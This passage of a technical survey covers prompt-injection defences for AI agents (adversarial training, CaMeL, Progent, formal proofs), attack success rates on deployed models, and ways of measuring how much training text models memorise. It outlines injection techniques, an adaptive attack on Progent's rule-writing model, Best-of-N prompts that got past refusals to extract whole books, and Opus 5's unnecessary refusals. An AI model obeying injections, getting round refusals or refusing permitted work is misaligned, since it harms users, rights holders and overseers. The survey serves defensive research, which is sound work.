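The test has only 40 cases, and the difference is 19 against 11. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the team chose these cases because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. If the two copies were equally robust, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. PISmith's collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons, but by only one or two cases, and it gave the stronger defence in the third by one case. It is safer to conclude that thousands of extra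 attacks brought no visible benefit than that they did harm.

The proposed explanation is that the tools' attacker models, which earn a reward for each success, keep using a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools also reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker satisfied this measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

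PIPETTE measures variety in technique instead. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors, the columns of a matrix X. The system then looks for a small dictionary D of basic techniques that can be combined to reproduce them:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_1$$

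The columns of Γ show which techniques each description uses, and the α term keeps the number of techniques per description small. For each new attack, a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how fully the known techniques explain it. A successful attack receives an extra reward of one minus that rating, so a reworded copy of a known attack gets almost no extra reward. The system regularly rebuilds the dictionary, which stops the attacker from repeatedly collecting the extra reward for the same new technique.

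When the same reinforcement learning used attacks collected this way, the worst-case attack success rate on Qwen3-4B fell to 20.0%. This doesn't prove variety was the cause, because PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, at 8,299 injections.

The full system adds RETA's two checks and a score for each token. The score compares the token's probability when the trainer tells the model to ignore the injection with its probability when the trainer tells it to obey. On Qwen3.6-27B, the evolutionary search succeeded in 5.0% of the 40 cases, compared with 30.0% against SecOPD. On GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded in 10.0%, compared with 92.5% against SecOPD. All the trained models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. But the search used attacker and judge models with only 4 billion parameters, and its prompts contained nothing about PIPETTE's design. SecOPD's results under different attacks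 suggest that a stronger attacker would succeed more often.

### Deployed models

Commercial models have improved quickly on fixed tests. One benchmark became too easy for Claude models and was replaced by a newer one that Gray Swan developed with Anthropic's help. The newer benchmark has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Anthropic's figures, reported by The Decoder, show that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

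In Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate without protective software fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. The smaller Sonnet 5 had an even lower rate, 0.93%. Much of the progress therefore seems to come from the models themselves, though the attacks may not have suited each model equally well.

Models with low attack success rates can also be too cautious. Chen and colleagues found that Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark where the agent often has to change its plan in response to the data. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and even the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, without any defence, completed 71.7%. Unnecessary refusals accounted for much of Opus 5's shortfall.

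Adaptive attackers have had mixed success against recent models. In *AutoPI* (2026), none of four adaptive attackers broke more than 6.2% of scenarios on Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5, or more than 10.5% when one group of office tasks was excluded. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack several models, including itself. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most robust of the models attacked, but 13% of attacks on it succeeded with 150 queries and 34% with the largest budget. An existing attack tool, run for comparison, broke only 2 of 80 scenarios.

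### Progress without a general solution

Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues argue that their results weaken the common view that nobody can rely on the model itself for security. The results partly support this. A few hours of training can turn an open model that almost any adaptive attack hijacks into one that resists most of them, with little loss of usefulness. In Chen and colleagues' AgentDojo test, the attacks that still worked cost a median of $13.20, up from $2.56.

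None of these methods provides a certified robustness guarantee, and neither team says it has solved the problem. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A 2% attack success rate within 15 attempts is low for one user, but an attacker who plants the same text where a million agents will find it needs only a few of them to follow it.

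The consistency target also has limits. It assumes that the software correctly labels every piece of text as trusted or untrusted. It works best when the model should respond as if the injected text were missing, which isn't the case when a user asks for a translation of an email full of instructions. It also doesn't protect against false information. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to plant some, such as a made-up bug report that leads a coding agent to install the attacker's package as the fix. The report contains no instructions, and an agent that ignored all bug reports would be useless. To resist the attack, the agent has to recognize that the report is false, which people also fail to do at times.

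## Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Training makes it less likely that an injection will hijack an agent. A developer can also assume that one eventually will, and limit the damage. If the hotel agent has no email tool while it compares prices, it cannot follow even a persuasive instruction on a web page to forward the user's messages. Ordinary software around the model enforces the limit by checking each action against fixed rules.

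Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that developers fixed it by setting the structure of each command before adding the user's text. Trying to recognise malicious text had worked less well.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

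In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes that text. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers only by name, so it can have "summary 1" displayed without receiving its contents.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes a gap in that design. Willison (2025) gives an example of the gap in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a tool call, but can replace Bob's address with their own. The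 privileged model never sees the address, so the document goes to the attacker.

CaMeL handles the same request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program opens the notes, asks the quarantined model for the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and emails it.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. The quarantined model has to return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
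3. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might always allow reading the notes, but allow sending an email only to a trusted recipient.
5. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter doesn't trust it. Unless it is already on the user's list of trusted addresses, the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

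A value computed from other values inherits all their sources:

$$\text{sources}(f(a,b))=\text{sources}(a)\cup\text{sources}(b)$$

Having the quarantined model extract the address therefore doesn't make it trusted, because the result still carries the tag of the notes.

### What CaMeL protects and what it doesn't

The design protects control flow, meaning which steps the agent takes, because the program is complete before the agent reads any outside text. It also protects data flow, meaning which values reach which tools, as far as the policy covers it. Neither protection ensures that the content is true. If a planted hotel review causes the quarantined model to write a false summary, the user will still receive it. CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks that only change text.

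How well CaMeL protects control flow depends on the program its privileged model writes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out whichever tool call the file named. This let the file's author choose the agent's steps, and two attacks succeeded with policy checks off.

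How well data-flow controls protect an agent depends on their policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. The 2026 paper reports that these attacks succeeded in 23.1% of cases against CaMeL with its normal policies and in none with strict ones. The other defences let through between 22.2% and 50.0% of the attacks. Complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

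The tracking itself has gaps. Suppose a program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if an account balance is below some threshold. If the balance is higher, the second assignment never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its value now reveals something about the balance. The attacker doesn't write the program, so this gap matters only if the privileged model happens to write one like it. CaMeL's designers had already demonstrated two other indirect leaks.

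### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind many of the injection results in earlier sections. It has 97 user tasks set in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. It pairs each task with every attacker goal for the same software, which gives 629 attack cases. Banking, for example, has 16 tasks and nine goals, or 144 cases. A program then inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded.

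CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack within its threat model succeeded. Later teams confirmed its security but measured a much larger loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL. When not under attack, it completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own defence. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL with policy checks blocked every banking attack but completed 37.5% of tasks, about half as many as without the checks.

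The tests used different models and versions of the software, which probably explains part of the spread. CaMeL's performance also depends on how developers document their tools. Its program has to process a tool's output before any model has seen an example, so the tool's description must state the output's format, which AgentDojo's descriptions don't do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that adding the formats was necessary for reasonable performance, as it had been in the original evaluation.

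A perfect security score on AgentDojo is also easier to get than it looks. In 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a program written for the user's task would never contain. Planning first generally stops these attacks without any tracking. In the other 47 cases, CaMeL with one model resisted 138 of 141 attempts even without policy checks, so these fixed attacks are a weak test of how much the policy adds.

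Garby and colleagues' own agent, which tracks data in a similar way, resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked it to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced that bill with a different one. CaMeL's original evaluation had a failure of the same kind. Tracking cannot prevent this without blocking all such payments, because the user did ask the agent to pay whatever bill the file contained.

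### Comparison with a robustness certificate

Like a certificate from randomised smoothing, a restriction on tools covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. For an agent with a set A of permitted actions, the restriction guarantees that

$$\text{actions}(z,m)\subseteq A\quad\text{for every injected text }z\text{ and every model behaviour }m$$

The certificate guarantees that the output stays fixed as long as the attacker's changes are within a limit. The restriction rules out every action outside A, whatever the attacker writes and however much the model's text changes. It is therefore closer to validity than to stability, as Ghitu and Wicker define them for generated text. It relies on assumptions about the surrounding software rather than about how the model responds to attacks, whereas smoothing has to measure the model's votes.

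CaMeL comes without a proof of this kind. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves one for simplified agents that fix their plan before reading outside text. The proof compares the agent with a reference copy that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys an injection. The agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an injection lets an attacker distinguish two possible values of the user's private data, the attacker could also distinguish them using the reference copy. For example, if a calendar assistant sends the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains that availability reveals nothing new, but one that obtains a password-reset code does.

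Dongol's main theorem is that the agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. Removing the tools later leaves time for the model to obey the injection. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the result.

The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets. It also assumes that the attacker may see the content and order of messages but not their timing. The software has to meet seven conditions, including that every tool call passes through the monitor and that a refused call leaves no trace the attacker can see. The theorem needs far more assumptions of this sort than a smoothing certificate does, and an engineer can break one by connecting a new tool.

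"Relatively secure" can also be a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The definition covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes the user's files without revealing anything doesn't count. Dongol gives the example of a task that lets an outsider guess a secret and answers only yes or no. For any two secrets, some guess would distinguish them, so an injection that reveals the whole secret at once adds no new leak under the definition.

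### Progent: rules for each tool call

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule can name a tool and limit its arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

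$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic, checks this condition without using a language model. Any change that would allow a new call needs someone's approval, so an injection that fools the model proposing the rules can't add a permission by itself.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss of usefulness. The team automatically approved every proposed rule change in that test to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% doesn't depend on the guarantee. When the initial rules stayed fixed, the attack success rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every added permission, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval.

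Progent doesn't track where an argument came from. If the rules allow payments to any account, an injection can supply the account number. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as a page that persuades the agent to choose the attacker's product.

### An adaptive attack on the rule-writing model

The model that proposes new permissions is the obvious part of Progent to attack, because it reads untrusted text. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues wrote an injection meant to make this model add permission for a malicious action, by presenting the action as a routine step that the user had already authorised.

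The test used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules. It paired eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo with every attacker goal, and ran three times. The last row of the table gives the share of user tasks that the agent completed while under attack.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
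| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's task completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. Progent's weakest component therefore withstood the attack, but the test used a single handwritten template that nobody had optimised. The defence also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

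In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against a more flexible attack. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only information about how often earlier versions had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against the filter PIGuard from zero to 28.0%, while the rate against Progent reached only 7.7%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models.

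These attackers had far fewer resources than Nasr and colleagues, who did not test defences in which the model plans its actions before reading untrusted text. Progent and CaMeL have done better than the filters under adaptive attack, but they have not been tested as rigorously.

### When the plan depends on the data

Suppose a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. Nobody can plan the task without reading the list, and anyone who can edit the list can add instructions to it. *Twin Agent* (2026) explains that a plan made in advance can't use information that appears only during the task unless the system replans. Replanning lets outside text influence the agent's actions again.

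Most of this loss of usefulness does not show up on AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes. All 60 tasks in the paper's own benchmark do, and they also require the agent to follow helpful instructions in outside text, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks because it follows its first plan. Progent also lost much of its usefulness, because accurate rules are harder to write when there are more tools.

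Open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues found that, without a defence, fixed injections hijacked GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of AgentDojo cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text. When the user named the action, the rate was at most 63.9%. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, partly because its rules for many open-ended requests allowed only tools that read data. Those rules also prevented the agent from doing what the user asked.

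Asking the user to approve uncertain steps lets the agent complete some of these tasks, but people who are asked often start approving everything. Broad approvals can also be misused. In one of Dongol's examples, a user permits the agent to send one email, and an injection uses that permission to send a message containing private data. Requiring the user to approve the exact text and recipient prevents this.

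Agents that operate a screen or keep a memory need further protection. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to graphical interfaces, where a fake cookie banner can still steer an agent that is following a legitimate plan. *SPA* (2026) stores the tags along with the data to deal with injections that an agent saves during one request and acts on during a later one.

### Adding restrictions to a trained model

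A trained model may ignore injected instructions that the rules would let through, such as one to distort a summary or misuse a permitted tool, and the rules still apply when the training fails. Shi and colleagues tested the combination against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Adding Progent's rules cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% on Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% on Meta-SecAlign-70B. Meta-SecAlign-70B is much weaker against adaptive attacks, so the rules probably matter more than these small differences suggest.

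Newer models can resist many amateur attacks without any such rules. In a public challenge, people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody extracted its secret. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, still advises against relying on the model where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Even if the attempts were independent and equally good, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a success rate of one in 2,000, and a more skilled attacker could do better. The hotel agent could use a well-trained model to read the pages, without access to an email tool during that step, and send its price comparison only after the user has approved the exact message and recipient.

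## Measuring how much training text a model gives up

Restricting an agent's tools does not remove training text stored in the model's weights. An extraction attack tries to recover that text. Unlike an adversarial example, it often needs no optimisation, because an ordinary prefix may be enough to make the model output the text. A program can check for success by comparing the output with the original, but a match is harder to interpret, because a good language model can also complete many sentences it never saw in training.

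In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others published the first paper on extracting training text from large language models. Two years later, a team led by Milad Nasr got ChatGPT to reproduce training text with a repetitive prompt unrelated to that text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Extracting books from production language models* that the team couldn't inspect ChatGPT's training data, so it counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a stand-in collection of likely training text. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters.

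### The 50-token test

In the usual test, the tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data and gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 38 words). The model then generates 50 more by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted if the new tokens match the original exactly. Developers often publish the share of tested passages extracted this way when they release a model.

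Greedy decoding produces one answer per prompt, so the test takes little compute, but it can miss text that the model often produces under ordinary sampling. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the open model Pythia 12B. In one continuation, the correct token was the most probable for the first 36 tokens but only the second most probable for the 37th, so greedy decoding chose a different token and the rest of the output diverged from the original. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly.

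They propose measuring that chance directly. If z₁, …, z₅₀ are the tokens of the true continuation and x is the prefix, a single sample reproduces all of them with probability

$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{50}p(z_t\mid x,\,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

Small differences in per-token probability have a large effect over 50 tokens. If every token has probability 0.99, the whole continuation has probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. If every token has probability 0.9, the probability is about 0.5%.

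An attacker can sample repeatedly, as with a jailbreak, and the same formula for repeated attempts applies. To have a chance q of seeing the text at least once, the attacker needs

$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

samples. At 0.9 per token, this means roughly 135 samples for an even chance and 890 for a 99% chance. At 0.8 per token, an even chance already takes nearly 49,000. An attacker who can check a guess, for example by dialling a phone number, loses little by drawing 134 wrong answers first.

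A tester with access to the model's probabilities can run the model once over the known passage to get the probability of every token in it, without drawing any samples. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 Wikipedia passages by drawing 1,000 samples for each, and the results agreed.

The next test used 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of office correspondence in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 3.07% of the passages from Pythia 12B, while unlimited sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step would eventually extract 16.07%. For the smaller Pythia 2.8B, the figures were 1.3% and 9.04%.

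The greedy rate can also overstate leakage. On Pythia 2.8B, an attacker needs more than 17 samples per passage before the share of passages with a 50% chance of appearing reaches the greedy rate. A service that strictly limits repeated queries may leak less than the standard test suggests. The two measures can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo leaked more text under sampling at every number of attempts.

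### Copies with small differences

Exact matching rejects a copy that differs from the original by one comma. In March 2026, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) published a way to count such copies in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They accept a continuation if at most five insertions, deletions or substitutions of tokens would turn it into the original. The quantity to measure is the total probability of all acceptable continuations:

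$$\sum_{v\,:\,d(v,z)\le 5}p(v\mid x)$$

Here d is the number of edits. The sum has too many terms to compute directly, because with a vocabulary of 32,000, allowing just two substitutions in 50 tokens already gives over a trillion versions. Estimating the sum by sampling takes about 100,000 samples per passage when it is 0.1%, the lowest value the team counts as extraction.

Their method, a form of beam search, looks only at the most probable continuations:

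1. Keep up to 20 partial continuations, and extend each with its 40 most probable next tokens. This gives up to 800 candidates.
2. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and repeat.
3. After the last token, take all 800 candidates, discard those more than five edits from the original, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The search may drop some acceptable copies, so the result is a lower bound. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

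Looking at so few candidates works because memorised text stays close to the model's first choices. A token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens would bring a continuation's probability below 0.1%. A 50-token continuation with a probability above 0.1% can therefore contain at most nine of them.

On 10,000 Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B gave these extraction rates:

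| | Exact copies | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test, in the top left cell, found less than a quarter of what the broadest measure found.

The difference was also large for *The Great Gatsby*. On Llama 2 70B, exact matching missed 1,606 of the 4,324 passages that the new method counted as extractable. For 1,289 of these, the exact wording had no chance of appearing, because at least one of its tokens was outside the model's 40 most probable. In one case, the model had a 77.7% chance of producing a copy that differed only in the spacing around a dash, which a rights holder would probably consider the same text. The model may have trained on several editions, which would explain some of the differences from the exact text.

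### Comparing with text the model never saw

A match of either kind shows that the model can produce the text, but not that it memorised it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, July 2026), by much of the same team, addresses this problem. It begins with a deliberately flawed test, in which the team gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B a passage and told it to repeat the passage word for word. The model succeeded on 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and on 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after its training ended. The similar rates show that it was copying from the prompt, although the first figure alone would look like massive memorisation.

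Their main experiment applied the same comparison to ordinary prefixes. It used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the base model's training data and 5,000 controls from entries dated after the training cutoff. With greedy decoding, the model correctly completed the next ten tokens of 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate on the controls was 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single control that resembled text in the training data. Exact matches are therefore good evidence of memorisation in this setting at 50 tokens, but often not at ten.

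To turn the comparison into a test, the team scores each passage by the probability p_z from above and asks how many of the N controls score at least as high:

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{controls scoring at least as high as } z\}}{N+1}$$

A passage counts as memorised if this value is at or below a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, a passage has to score higher than the fifth-highest control. That control had a probability of 0.95 for ten-token continuations but only about nine in a million for 50-token continuations, because the model almost never completes that much unfamiliar text correctly.

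Subtracting the false positives reverses the order of the raw rates. The team then found memorisation in 2.64% of passages with 50-token continuations and in 1.06% with ten-token ones. Longer continuations match less often, but each match is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

Hayes and colleagues had made a less formal comparison, using 10,000 spam emails that Pythia 2.8B had not trained on. Even with 500,000 samples per email, only 0.3% had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. This supports their results, although spam isn't a close match for office email.

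The guarantee depends on how closely the controls match the tested passages in source, format and length, and the controls must not be near-copies of training text. It limits the chance of a false alarm for each passage separately, so a tester who checks thousands should expect some. A passage that the test does not flag may still be memorized, and a different prompt might extract it.

A ten-token match may well be enough to show that a model has memorized a phone number. A model can predict the end of a common phrase from general patterns in English, but it can't predict a stranger's number that way. A tester could confirm this by replacing the real number with made-up ones in the same kind of sentence and comparing the probabilities the model assigns. If the made-up numbers are all far less probable than the real one, even a short match is strong evidence of memorization.

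### Memorised text that nobody could extract

Some questions, including many in copyright law, are about one particular book. Cooper and colleagues tested four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, using a later book by the same author as a control for each. They first had to remove quotations of older works. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen many times. They then scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout both books and used the highest score in the control as the threshold.

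By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The share was lower for *The Hunger Games*, at 53.3%, and for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, at 31.3%. The model had memorised essentially none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*, where only one passage exceeded the threshold. Each threshold comes from a single control book, so the false-positive rate isn't guaranteed, and another control might have scored higher. But the results don't depend much on the exact threshold. Raising it 100,000-fold still leaves 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* above it.

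The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples for a 95% chance of seeing a passage with probability 10⁻²¹. At a thousand samples per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The team therefore calls text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison and an attacker could obtain it within a realistic number of queries. With 100,000 queries per passage, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* was 12.3% for exact copies and 18.7% with up to five edits.

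*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* gives two figures for the same book and model. The 68.5% figure is relevant to what the weights contain, and the 12.3% figure to what a user could extract by sampling. The second figure isn't fixed, because a better search can sometimes reach text that sampling can't.

Averages over a whole training set hide differences between books. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book from a short snippet of its opening. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model named the book's characters but made up the prose. Published estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data vary with the model, the data and the test, and are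 of little use for judging either book.

### Whole books from commercial systems

Those tests need the model's probabilities, which companies seldom provide for their hosted products. These products also have filters, and chatbot training makes a model less likely to continue a passage. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they could still extract books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

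The researchers gave each model a short passage from a book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and asked for the rest. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking the model to continue without supplying more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused it, so the researchers used Best-of-N, which tries many scrambled versions of a request, to get the first reply.

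The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| System | Best-of-N attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

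The recovered share counts only near-exact passages that appear in the right order and are at least 100 words long, because shorter matches could be coincidence. This excludes some genuine extraction, such as passages the system produced out of order.

The team tried 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the United States. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of each of four books: the Harry Potter book, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less, but that can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 is about 3,700 words. As a control, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems' training cutoffs, and none of the systems could continue it.

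The figures don't rank the systems by how much they memorised, because the team tuned the settings separately for each system and mostly reported the best single run. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly changed the share recovered. GPT-4.1's share was 4.0% mainly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The team recovered more when it restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, but this also gave the system more of the original text to work from.

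The systems date from 2025, so the results don't show how much training text current ones would reproduce. The team notified the four companies in September 2025 and found three months later that the procedure still worked on some systems.

### Searching for a prompt shorter than the text

A refusal can hide memorised text from any test that relies on ordinary prompts. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, get around this by using adversarial search as a measuring tool. They look for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce a text y exactly under greedy decoding. If x* is that prompt, the adversarial compression ratio is

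$$\mathrm{ACR}(y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where the bars count tokens. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt is shorter than the text. The idea is that the missing information must then have come from the weights.

The search starts with five random tokens and optimises them with GCG, the token search used for jailbreaks. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one fewer token. If it fails, it adds five tokens and allows more steps. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one.

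On the open model Pythia-1.4B, nearly half of a set of famous quotes had a ratio above 1. None of 100 random token strings did, nor did any of the sampled sentences from news articles published after the model was trained. These controls suggest that the search can't compress just any text.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* found an exception. It ran the search with Llama 2 13B on a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The search found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token sentence, a ratio of 1.05. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky had a ratio of 1.21, which isn't much higher. The prompt for Brunson's sentence contained several words from the sentence itself, and the ratio doesn't penalise this.

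The counterexample is weaker than it looks because the team relaxed the criterion so that a prompt only had to give the sentence an average probability of 0.9 per token. Over 23 tokens, that guarantees only about a 9% chance of getting the whole sentence in one sample. The original definition requires greedy decoding to produce the sentence exactly, but in 11 of the team's 16 runs, the released code accepted prompts that failed to do this.

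There is also reason to distrust ratios only slightly above 1, because a prompt can be shorter than a sentence and still contain more than enough information to specify it. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each freely chosen prompt token can carry about 15 bits of information, so 22 tokens can carry about 330. If a model predicts a sentence well enough to need only four bits per token, a 23-token sentence takes 92. Schwarzschild and colleagues allow for a stricter threshold but used 1 in their experiments.

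The ratio is more useful for comparing the same text before and after a developer tries to make a model forget or withhold it, because predictable wording should affect both measurements similarly. When Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotes, it refused an ordinary request for one, but the search still found a prompt of nearly the same length as before that produced it. They also fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on facts about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps, it could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, which would have suggested to a developer using only the completion test that the facts were gone, but a considerable share still had ratios above 1.

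## Reducing memorisation and leakage of training text

Developers can reduce how much training text a model reproduces by cleaning the data, changing the training method, altering the trained weights, or checking each reply before a user sees it.

Besides extraction, models are vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on letters about its HIV patients, learning that a letter was in the training set reveals the patient's diagnosis, even if the model never outputs any of the letter. The simplest attack checks whether the model's loss on the record is low, because models usually predict text they were trained on better than similar text they weren't.

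*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found membership inference difficult on large pretrained models. These models may be trained on most text only once, and text outside their training data closely resembles text in it. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) showed that stronger attacks can succeed, but they require training several reference models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reported that fine-tuned models are much easier to attack because fine-tuning sets are small and developers often train on them several times.

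### Removing duplicates

Web data contains many repeated passages, and models reproduce these disproportionately often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

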